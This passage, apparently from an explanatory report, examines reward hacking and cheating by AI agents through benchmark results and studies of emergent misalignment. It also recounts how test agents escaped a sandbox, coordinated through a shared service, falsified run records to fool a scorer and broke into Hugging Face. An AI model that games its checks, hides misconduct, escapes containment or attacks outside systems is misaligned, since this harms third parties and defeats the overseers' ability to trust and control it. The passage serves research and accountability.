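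The highest rates come from Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CHEATBENCH*, who tested nine recent agents in ten categories, from mathematical research to creative writing. Each assignment makes it clear that the user expects honest work, for example by presenting the task as a job interview, and leaves a clue that leads to somebody else's answer. Noticing the clue is allowed. Following it to the answer generally counts as cheating, even if the agent then discloses what it did. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall rate, at 11.2 per cent. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were near the middle with 46.0 and 47.4 per cent, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, at 77.9 per cent. (One category measures how far a model shifts its estimates towards the user's opinions, so the overall figure is not strictly a share of runs.)

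Honest work could not succeed in several of these categories. In a jigsaw-counting task, the checker rejects the true number of pieces and accepts only a planted number. The checker for protein designs accepts only planted sequences, and the drawing competition ranks every valid entry sixth. Phan and colleagues wanted success to look possible, so that agents would not treat the task as broken and try to repair it. The agents had no obvious way to know that honest effort was useless, so their conduct is still informative. But the rates measure what agents do after honest attempts keep failing, under harsher conditions than in most office work.

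### Why the rates differ so much

Difficulty is one reason models game their tasks. Roth and colleagues made three of their games harder in five steps, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, and most models hacked more as the difficulty rose. Azarm and colleagues found that gaming rose from 1.9 per cent of the tasks that took the fewest turns to 5.0 per cent of those that took the most, but the overall correlation was close to zero.

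Changing one sentence of the prompt can also change how often a model cheats. Phan and colleagues repeated a chess test in which an agent could secretly consult a chess engine. The original prompt described the test as a measure of the agent's ability to beat the best chess algorithms. When they changed this to its "chess ability with other players", GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90 to 15 per cent and Claude Fable 5.1's from 30 per cent to zero, with twenty games for each prompt. No language model can beat the best chess algorithms by its own play, and Palisade's task had the same problem. An agent might reasonably take the original wording as a request to win by any means.

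Phan and colleagues also added short reminders to their own prompts. The table gives the overall rates for the four agents they tried this on.

| Prompt | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 47.4% | 46.0% | 36.7% | 74.9% |
| With a reminder to work alone and hand in its own answer | 4.2% | 16.3% | 22.0% | 79.6% |
| With "Don't cheat!" | 2.8% | 13.1% | 17.0% | 58.9% |

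Two words almost eliminated cheating by one agent, but another still cheated more than half the time. Roth and colleagues likewise found that forbidding hacks reduced but did not eliminate them. Threats had surprisingly little effect in their games, and Claude and Gemini models hacked less when the prompt said their existence depended on winning.

How often a model cheats also depends on the software that connects it to its tools. Excluding the category on users' opinions, Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6 per cent of cases with its developer's own software and in 96.6 per cent with a general-purpose alternative.

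Researchers also count hacking in different units. Roth and colleagues mark a whole sequence of three games as hacked if the agent hacked in any of them. An agent with an independent 10 per cent chance of hacking in each game would therefore get a rate of 27 per cent. In their longer sequences, the chances were far from independent, because a model that had used the hidden solution in one game almost always used it again.

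Older agents sometimes appear to game their tasks less because they find fewer opportunities to do so. On matched tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than three newer agents did. They also acted on a smaller share of the clues they found, so finding fewer doesn't fully explain the difference. Still, a test built for weaker models can understate gaming if its loopholes are hard to find, and overstate it in stronger models if the loopholes are more obvious than those in ordinary work.

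### When gaming spoils the measurement

A model that games a benchmark can make its own abilities hard to measure. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually measures a model's time horizon. It records how long human experts need for each of many software tasks, then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same standard software. Sol exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task had ruled out, and its estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated those runs.

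| Treatment of a cheating run | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as a failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as a success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. If the four count as failures, its success rate is 30 per cent and its horizon is shorter than 20 hours. If they count as successes, the rate is 70 per cent and the horizon is longer. If they are excluded, the rate is 50 per cent and the horizon is 20 hours. When METR discarded Sol's cheating runs, it had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

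None of these treatments is simply correct. Somebody who wants the work done should count a cheating run as a failure. Somebody who fears what the model could do if it tried may get too low an estimate that way, because a model that took a shortcut might also have managed the honest route. METR called none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the general trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

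METR had already found cheating among models inside AI companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) covers a pilot assessment from 16 February to 16 March, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. On the hardest tasks, 16 per cent of successful runs involved cheating, according to a newsletter's summary, *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. If a model appeared to succeed half the time, that would be 8 per cent of all its runs, plus any cheating that failed. The share of successes is more useful to leaderboard readers because it estimates how many of the reported passes are false.

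### Do models recognise gaming as unwanted?

Charles Ofria's organisms could not have known they were cheating on a test, because they could not represent one. Language models have learned from a vast amount of human writing about cheating, and researchers can question them. In 2025, after o3 had gamed a task, METR asked it whether its solution matched what the user had intended, and it answered no ten times out of ten.

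So o3 could apply the right standard when somebody raised the subject. That is weaker evidence about whether it applied the standard while acting. The question hints that something may be wrong, and the model might give the same answer about a transcript of another agent's work. Also asking the question after honest runs would make the test stronger, because a model that answers no every time isn't distinguishing gaming from honest work.

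The reasoning a model writes during a task is more direct evidence of what it intended. In one SysAdmin task, GPT-5 mini failed to build the program it had been asked for. It wrote that it would read the tests "to craft a wrapper that satisfies its checks", and then produced an imitation that gave the expected responses. This was not an accident, because the model planned to pass without doing the work. But its reasoning doesn't establish that it considered the plan unwanted, since it wrote no judgement of the plan.

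In one CheatBench case, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its skill. After the checker had rejected seven designs, the model found a colleague's submission. According to the recorded summary of its reasoning, it concluded that using someone else's work would misrepresent its abilities, "so I shouldn't look at or copy it". Its next command opened the file, so the stated intention was a poor guide to its behaviour. The summary is about as plain a sign as text can give that the model recognised copying as cheating, but this is a single case that Phan and colleagues chose as an illustration.

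Researchers often cannot see a model's reasoning. Most of the companies whose models Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues studied release only a summary of it or nothing. In the open models, the team noticed that reasoning training made comments about exploitable features more common, but could not tell whether the trained models thought about such features more or only wrote about them more. In SysAdmin, the model had to fill in the "thoughts" field with every command, so what it wrote there may be closer to an explanation for a reader than to a record of how it reached its decision.

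A model's written reasoning seems to be more trustworthy when the model cannot do the task without it. METR (2025) gave models clues and checked whether their written reasoning revealed that they had used them. When a model could not use a clue without reasoning in writing, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice. Written reasoning should therefore tend to reveal elaborate exploits, but a model may carry out a simple one without writing out any steps, so the lack of any mention is only weak evidence that no exploit occurred.

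Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model penalised for writing about its intention to cheat learned to leave the intention out and went on cheating. For this reason, METR welcomed OpenAI's decision not to penalise Sol during training for what it wrote in its reasoning. METR was also somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. It added that it might worry more about a future model with a cleaner record, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

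Behaviour can provide evidence of whether a model knows it is gaming a task, without relying on the model's own account. The reminder "Don't cheat!" cut GPT-6 Astra's rate from 47.4 to 2.8 per cent, even though it names no file or forbidden action. The most likely explanation is that the model could tell which of the available actions was cheating even before it was reminded. However, a reminder might also make an agent explore less in general, which would lower the rate without any such recognition, and the rates alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

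Concealment is also evidence of awareness, because it is hard to explain why a system would hide an action unless it had registered, in some form, that somebody would object. METR's 2026 assessment documented 44 incidents in which agents exceeded their tasks, deceived the people in charge of them, or did both. One agent designed an exploit to erase itself after use so that a check of the files would not find it. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct.

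In CheatBench, agents cheated more often when they suspected a test. They cheated in 74.6 per cent of the episodes where they wrote that someone might be testing their honesty, and in 62.3 per cent of the others. This doesn't show that suspicion encourages cheating, because an agent that has found the planted clue has both a reason to suspect a trap and the means to cheat.

### Does gaming spread to other misconduct?

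Two studies from 2025 found that training a language model to exploit a scorer also changed its behaviour elsewhere. This suggests that gaming by a language model is not an isolated defect like the number overflow in Robert Feldt's landing simulator, which affected only landings with very large forces. If it were, the training might have made the model better at exploiting similar scorers, but its other behaviour should have stayed the same.

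For *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues collected about a thousand examples of an assistant gaming small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function, and trained several models further on them. The models went on to game new kinds of task and to prefer graders who knew less. GPT-4.1 also began to misbehave where there was nothing to game, in ways that did not appear in the examples. It gave harmful advice, wrote about wanting to rule over people and tried to avoid being shut down.

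That study trained models to imitate gaming that people had selected. In November 2025 MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, in which a model learned to game through reinforcement learning. They first gave it documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training programme that they knew could be gamed. At about the time it learned to game those tasks, other kinds of misconduct rose sharply in tests. It cooperated with fictional criminals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training using conversations made it behave well in conversation, but much of the misconduct remained when it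 worked as an agent.

The researchers repeated the training with an instruction telling the model that gaming was acceptable in this setting. The model still gamed the tasks more than 99 per cent of the time, but its misconduct elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. This technique is called inoculation prompting. Tan and colleagues had described a general form of it a month earlier, in which developers ask for an unwanted trait during training so that the model shows less of it later, when they no longer ask for it.

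The exploits, the scorer and the rewards were the same in both versions, so the exploits alone cannot explain the spread. The Anthropic researchers' explanation is that, in the text a language model learns from before any of this training, people who cheat against instructions also tend to lie and do harm. Rewarding a model for forbidden cheating may therefore strengthen that wider pattern too. Permission breaks the link, much as bluffing at poker does not suggest that a player is dishonest at work. This is a hypothesis, but unlike an account of gaming as a local fault in the code, it predicts the effect of permission.

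It also changes what a repair has to do. After a simulator overflows, an engineer can correct the number format and rerun the experiment. Correcting the coding tests after a model has trained on them would stop that exploit from working, but would not undo whatever else the model had learned from being rewarded for it. Closing the loopholes before training, or using inoculation prompting during it, deals with the problem earlier. The drawback of inoculation is that the model still learns to game, which users don't want either.

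These experiments show that the spread can happen, but they don't measure how common it is in the models people use. MacDiarmid and colleagues taught their model about the exploits and chose tasks they knew could be exploited. The closest later result, an August 2026 study by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, cited by Phan and colleagues, has a similar limit because it also used deliberately vulnerable tasks. Training on those tasks produced agents that attacked other organisations' systems in simulations to earn higher rewards. OpenAI named reward gaming as a contributing factor in a case outside the laboratory, its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

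The seven released models compared in SysAdmin show no sign of a simple link between gaming and power-seeking. GPT-5 mini had the highest gaming score and, after correction, the second-lowest rate of power-seeking, at 0.28 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the second-lowest gaming score and the highest rate of power-seeking, at 5.56 per cent, although Azarm and colleagues attribute part of that to the model hallucinating instructions. Seven models from four companies, each with its own safety training, are too few to contradict the experiments, but they do show that a model's wider conduct cannot be inferred from its gaming rate alone.

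## What happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and what was blamed?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed the attack. The agents were trying to pass the test, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly.

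Most of what we know comes from two reports published in late August, one by OpenAI and one by METR. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) after six days at OpenAI's offices.

### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks and measures whether a model can turn a weakness in a program into a working attack. Each task names the weakness to use. To prove that it got in, the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. According to METR, the instructions made clear that the agent could use only the named weakness and would fail if it got the flag any other way. The flag is a proxy for skill at attacking software, and it shows that skill only if the agent obtained it by the intended route.

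OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran them without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in its public products and without the fuller instructions that models get in those products. METR attributes about 95 per cent of the attacking agents to an unreleased research model and about 5 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and collaborate with other agents, and it gave some agents enough computing budget to work for days.

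Many tasks could not be solved honestly because the named weakness gave no way to reach the flag. ExploitGym's developers had not intended this, and METR cites their estimate that the problem affects 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs. OpenAI instead counted the tasks that no model had ever solved, and found 198 out of 898, or 22 per cent. If both figures are right, models must have "solved" some impossible tasks by getting the flag another way. Alternatively, the developers' estimate may be too high.

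Tasks that no model had solved caused most of the trouble. They made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, and such a task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

### How the agents came to cooperate

From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own container, and meant them to be isolated from one another. But they all installed software through one shared service, where they could see traces of each other's activity. Late on 8 July an agent with an impossible task used the service to post a request for help. By 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

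Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking its target. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check the record of each run and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. As METR understands it, OpenAI never implemented such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they calculated. Instead, they spent days trying to defeat the check they expected, by looking for ways to swap the target programs for easier ones, falsify their own records or interfere with the scoring.

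The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Some agents sought records of other ExploitGym runs, stored on the site, that might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. By the next afternoon about 700 agents had joined the attack, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours. They gained extensive access to Hugging Face's internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the following day. Kumari reported in *Decoded* that Hugging Face had found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

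The first accounts said that the agents were looking for the answers. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) compared them to students looking for answers someone had already shared, and OpenAI's August report still describes them as looking for solutions. METR places more emphasis on their interest in the scorer. It had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier runs. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 per cent and finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

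METR did not have time to check those classifications in detail. The two motives also overlap, since a record of an earlier run might contain both an answer and a clue about the scoring. But METR's account fits the sequence of events better, because the board could already produce the flags and the agents still needed a way to make a flag look honestly earned.

### Did the agents know, and did anyone tell them to cooperate?

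METR found strong evidence that the agents often recognised their behaviour as unintended, and no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task. It checked this in a sample of only 10 to 30 transcripts. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

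Such scruples rarely changed what the agents did. In one exception, an agent that could have sent email from a computer the group had broken into asked the board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. A second agent objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to gain access, and the first dropped the idea. Across all the transcripts, METR found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none did.

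At least a fifth of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own runs, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them small tests. When agents gave a reason, they said they wanted to fool the automated scorer. METR found little sign that they were trying to hide from people, but it could not rule out better-concealed attempts.

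The reports contain no sign that anyone at OpenAI told these agents to coordinate. One agent noted that its task did not instruct the agents to help each other. Training is a more likely cause. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes they generalised this to improvised channels. Once on the board, agents also received assignments from other agents, and METR suggests they may have taken these as instructions.

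Specification gaming explains the agents' cooperation less well than it explains the rest of the incident. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, so that others could learn about the scorer. An agent that only wanted a high score for itself would not do that. Several of these agents believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing a calculated flag and so had little to lose. Others had plenty of budget left and wrote about helping their peers.

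### An objective that failed and an environment that leaked

OpenAI had two separate problems. An agent could pass the test without doing the task, and the test environment did not contain the agents. If the environment had contained them, they would still have tried to cheat, but the only damage would have been some unreliable scores, like those that spoiled METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon. Far fewer agents would have looked for a way out if every task had been solvable, though the shared service would have been just as exposed.

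A stricter scorer would probably not have been enough. The agents already believed the scorer was strict, and they responded by trying to deceive it. When a task has no honest solution, an agent can pass a strict scorer only by cheating more elaborately. It would have been more useful to remove the impossible tasks or let agents report them, which sharply reduced gaming in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' data-entry test.

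Training had also rewarded the kind of behaviour that led to the break-in. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a hidden software library by testing inputs against it. The agent found a way to read the library itself, copied it and was rewarded. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but its interface couldn't set one. It took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over the course of a training run that contributed to the research model.

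### What OpenAI's staff saw

A September article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists called the incident mainly a human failure, according to Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026). Townhall, a conservative news site, also says OpenAI's engineers recognised that a model was exploiting a weakness in the software service and chose not to intervene. OpenAI's chronology partly supports this.

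| Date | What agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May | Used the shared service during training to leave each other notes and reach the internet | An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service during an ExploitGym run | On-call staff traced an alert to the run and advised that they did not need to stop it |
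| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Found the takeover, rebuilt the service and blocked the weakness behind it |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | Restarted the cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Had not yet detected the attack |
| 19–21 July | Took control of parts of OpenAI's own systems | Followed up an alert, found the link to Hugging Face and disclosed it |

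Staff saw agents misusing the service in June and let the run continue. They knew by then that the agents were using it as a message board and a route into the network, though they seem to have discovered the administrator takeover only on 5 July. This does not mean that they knowingly allowed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says that it did not detect the attack until 19 July, six days after it had ended, and that the agents had used a new weakness rather than the one staff had blocked.

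OpenAI says its security leaders did not grasp the significance of the message board when they allowed the tests to restart. The research model had been in training while agents could use the earlier board and reach the internet, so the slow response may have helped teach it the behaviour. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signals.

Townhall also reports that the supposed 1,200 rogue systems were really "one model run 1,200 times". This is roughly right about the model, since the research model accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents, but it leaves out that the copies were more dangerous together because they shared discoveries and divided up the work. METR believes they achieved things a single long-running agent probably could not have.

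### What METR could not examine

METR's report is good evidence about the agents but contains very little about the people involved. OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI and METR agreed to exclude the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the company's own investigation and planned fixes. METR also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. For now, the only account of what staff knew in June and July comes from OpenAI.

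Even the evidence about the agents has gaps. METR could not question the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent they were analysing. METR didn't catch them lying but is not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

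OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR says that OpenAI withheld nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It acknowledges that it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in when it made decisions about drafting and redactions, but it stands by its findings.

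### The case that people failed

Security specialists mostly blamed the agents' environment. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) described "a classic security isolation/segregation failure", because the supposedly isolated agents shared a component that had network access. Horatau points out that designers of modern sandboxes (closed environments for running untrusted code) assume that something will eventually get out, so they add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage.

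Researchers interviewed by Scientific American had reached a similar view before they had many details. Casper thought the test was "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored", and the August reports bear out both criticisms. Saxe said OpenAI should probably have found a way to cut the test off from the outside world, though he acknowledged he did not know how it was set up. Hobbhahn said a company building such an AI has to be able to contain it.

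The ExploitGym team had apparently planned for this. Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist on the team, said in a ZDNET article reposted by SoylentNews that the test is designed for isolated sandboxes with tightly restricted network access. Companies may use their own sandboxes instead, as OpenAI did. OpenAI had blocked direct access to the internet, although the article suggests it may have overlooked a reasonable precaution. The shared service offered a way around the block.

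OpenAI later disclosed that the agents had also reached credentials for four accounts on other services. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at CSET, says in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* that this "wasn't so much a breach as the front door was left open". His description fits credentials left on the public internet, but it fits the main attack less well, because the agents also found and exploited weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems.

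Other critics objected mainly to the word "rogue". The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport collected examples of alarmed early coverage, including an Associated Press story that mentioned the director of *The Terminator*. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* complained of "hundreds of breathless headlines". Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argued that self-serving hype was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes.

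Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, goes further and argues that the agents were not "cheating" or "hacking" but following a logical path that nobody had properly closed off. After METR's report, it is hard to accept that they were not cheating or hacking. The path was logical and badly guarded, but agents that note an attack is out of scope and then falsify records to get past a scorer are cheating in the ordinary sense of the word.

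### The case that nobody can yet prevent the behaviour

A week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Toner (2026), a former member of its board, wrote in Fortune that AI developers had long expected something like it, and that the best scientists and engineers "still don't know how to prevent it". In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom called the incident the clearest warning shot so far that AI is approaching a level of agency and intelligence at which it may become catastrophically dangerous. Platformer rejected the theory that the incident was a marketing stunt. It argued that OpenAI had lost control of its models, which then hacked one of its partners, and that the company did not notice for several days.

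Whether Toner is right depends on whether the aim is to prevent models from attempting something like this or to stop their attempts from reaching outsiders. Nobody has shown how to train a capable model so that it never makes such an attempt. OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but that some still slip through. Anthropic soon disclosed that its own models had also attacked other organisations during safety tests. Stopping an attempt from reaching outsiders is a more familiar engineering problem, and OpenAI had left obvious gaps. But even this was harder than it sounds, because agents got back onto the internet within about a day of the restart, through a service that staff had just rebuilt to keep them in.

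OpenAI's later experiments give some support to both sides. When it ran the same kind of test with the software and instructions from its public products, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. People had chosen the original, stripped-down setup, and that choice evidently made a great difference. Yet a hundredfold reduction from 700 attacking agents would still leave seven, though so few might never have found each other. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Like Uber's simulation of its fatal crash, that claim rests on a company's own test of a case it already knew.

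In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warned on 3 November that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour may end up making OpenAI's defence for it. They want investigators to examine how OpenAI designed the environment and what its managers decided. They report that a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and a group of states are investigating the incident, and that Alabama, California, Florida and Montana have opened separate inquiries. These inquiries could test OpenAI's account of why staff let the June run continue and why the company restarted the tests in July.

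## Are these failures programming errors?

The argument for calling these failures bad programming is that people chose the objective, the system did what they had set it up to do, and a better objective would have prevented the harm. This argument doesn't depend on how the system works inside. OpenAI's boat raised its score, and Robodebt's software averaged incomes as officials had ordered. Changing the hospital software's target from cost to a mixture of health and cost removed most of the measured bias, even though the patients and their records stayed the same.

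Aerospace engineers reason about their own accidents in much the same way. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* lists 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, mostly in spacecraft and aircraft, in which software did something unwanted. As she remarks, one could argue that the software "performed exactly as programmed" in all of them, but it is more useful for an engineer to ask why people programmed it that way.

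### Coding slips and wrong requirements

Programmers use "bug" for almost anything that goes wrong, but engineers often distinguish errors, faults and failures. An error is a person's mistake, a fault is the defect it leaves in a program or document, and a failure is what happens when the fault makes the running system do the wrong thing. In Robert Feldt's landing simulator, the error was not considering how large a force could get, the fault was a number format too small to hold it, and the failure was a perfect score for a fatal landing.

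*Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight* also defines two ways that engineers check a system. Verification checks that the product meets its specifications and has no defects. Validation checks that it can do its intended job in the conditions where people will use it. Verification should catch an implementation error, in which the code departs from its specification, but it will usually miss a requirements error, in which the specification itself is wrong or incomplete.

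| Case | Did the system meet its specification? | Was the specification right? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landing simulator | No. A number overflowed | Yes, as far as anyone could tell |
| Circling boat | Yes. It raised the game's score | No. The score did not measure progress in the race |
| Hospital software | Yes. It predicted costs accurately | No. Cost was a poor guide to need |
| Robodebt | Yes. It averaged incomes as designed | No. An average does not show what somebody earned in a given fortnight |

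The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 was probably a requirements error too. Nancy Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* describes the most likely sequence. Each landing leg had a sensor to detect touchdown, and the software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown so that the lander would not tip over. The sensors also produced a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. Engineers knew about this, but the software requirements did not specifically describe it, so the programmers made no allowance for it. At a height of 40 metres the software started using the sensor data, treated the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines, and the lander hit the surface at 22 metres per second.

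Leveson, an accident researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that almost all software-related accidents involve flawed requirements or misunderstandings about what the software should do. The software does what its designers intended, but that behaviour is unsafe. She adds that most safety requirements are easiest to express as things the software must not do, yet specifications rarely include such statements and industry standards often forbid them. The objectives of learning systems tend to have the same gap. The program that designed a lens more than 20 metres thick had a list of goals but no limit on size.

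Leveson relies on data from a 1993 study by Robyn Lutz of 387 software errors in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Testers found all of them before the software went into use. According to a summary of the study, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), 87 of the errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo, together 54 per cent of the total, were safety-related, meaning that their effects could have been significant or catastrophic.

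Lutz traced these errors from the fault in the program to the human error behind it, and then to the weakness in the development process that had made the error likely. Judged by the program faults alone, many of them look like bad coding. In 52 per cent of the safety-related cases on Voyager and 47 per cent on Galileo, the software had the necessary function but did not follow the requirements for it. The main cause of such faults was that developers had not recognised or understood a requirement. Nearly half of the safety-related errors of this kind involved a missing requirement. Errors that were not safety-related came more often from the design phase.

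The same defect can count as a coding error or a requirements error, depending on how far back the investigator goes. Even a famous coding error can be disputed. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because a file of thruster data used English units instead of metric ones, and the official report seems to blame the programmers. Leveson gives two other accounts. A journalist claimed that the laboratory in charge had never specified the units. The developers said that the specification required metric units, but that the supplier's equation used English ones. An earlier team had included the conversion factor, 4.45, in an equation, and the new team did not notice it when adapting the software for a different thruster.

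Other data support a weaker claim than Leveson's "almost all". Prokop judged that extra code would have averted 22 of the 55 incidents (40 per cent), and that 10 of the 55 (18 per cent) were programming or computer science errors in the traditional sense. (The paper's abstract gives the second figure as 16 per cent, but its table of incidents supports 18.) Slides from NASA (2016) report that coding, interface and integration faults together were about as common as requirements and design faults, or more common. That count includes harmless faults, so it is compatible with Lutz's finding about dangerous ones. One case in Leveson's own sample also fits her claim poorly. An engineer entered a wrong constant, and a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit.

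By these definitions, the boat, the hospital software and Robodebt were ordinary engineering errors, not coding slips. "Bad programming" is accurate for them if programming includes deciding what the program is for. That decision is often the hardest part of the work, as the computer scientist Fred Brooks argued in a 1987 passage quoted in *Engineering Safety-Related Requirements for Software-Intensive Systems*.

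### Could anyone have written the right objective?

Calling something a requirements error implies that somebody could have got the requirement right. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give a reason from economics and law to doubt this. A contract, like a reward function, is an attempt to make somebody else act as its author wants. A complete contract would state what to do in every circumstance. Real contracts are usually incomplete, and perhaps have to be, because nobody can foresee every circumstance or afford to write them all down. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) restates the argument and adds that trying to make contracts complete makes them complex and strange.

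Incomplete contracts still work between people because laws, customs and common sense fill the gaps. Suppose a homeowner hires a decorator to paint a hall white by Friday. The contract does not mention the light switches, but the decorator will not paint over them, and if he did, a court would not accept the excuse that the contract didn't forbid it. A system that optimises a written objective cannot fill gaps this way unless somebody builds in that ability. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research into AI that can interpret incomplete instructions using the norms around them, as the decorator does. If they are right, gaps in objectives are normal, and calling every gap an error sets a standard that no designer can meet.

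An engineer can reply that safety has never required a complete specification. Lutz recommended "defensive design", which includes checks on incoming data, protection against overflow and planned behaviour for unexpected conditions. Such measures help in situations nobody has listed. The omissions that hurt people in deployed systems were also rarely obscure. Uber's trainers prepared their operators for jaywalkers, and the Australian government had legal advice about averaging.

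The reply is weaker where designers could not have foreseen the problem. Prokop classed nine of the 55 incidents as "unknown-unknowns", which the project could not have discovered with reasonable effort, although she calls this judgement highly subjective. Lutz and Mikulski report in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that spacecraft engineers continue to discover requirements after deployment. These machines had narrow jobs and expert designers. An agent with a command line and internet access can encounter far more situations, so its designers will probably miss more. It would be unfair to call each omission a mistake, but fairer to criticise designers who know their objective is incomplete and make no provision for what it leaves out.

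### Behaviour that no line of code produces

A programmer who knew how the Mars Polar Lander was lost could point to the place in the program that needed another check. Nobody can do this for a language model that copies an answer from a file. The model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which a training algorithm adjusted. The programs that train and run the model contain no instruction to open the file, so it is hard to say where the fault is if a fault has to be a defect in something people wrote.

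But engineers also count some mistakes outside the code as software errors. Prokop traced nine incidents to errors in stored data, including a wrong constant in the Titan rocket's software. By the same reasoning, the reward function and training tasks are part of what developers write, and developers can make mistakes in either. The weights result from those choices, much as a compiled program results from its source code.

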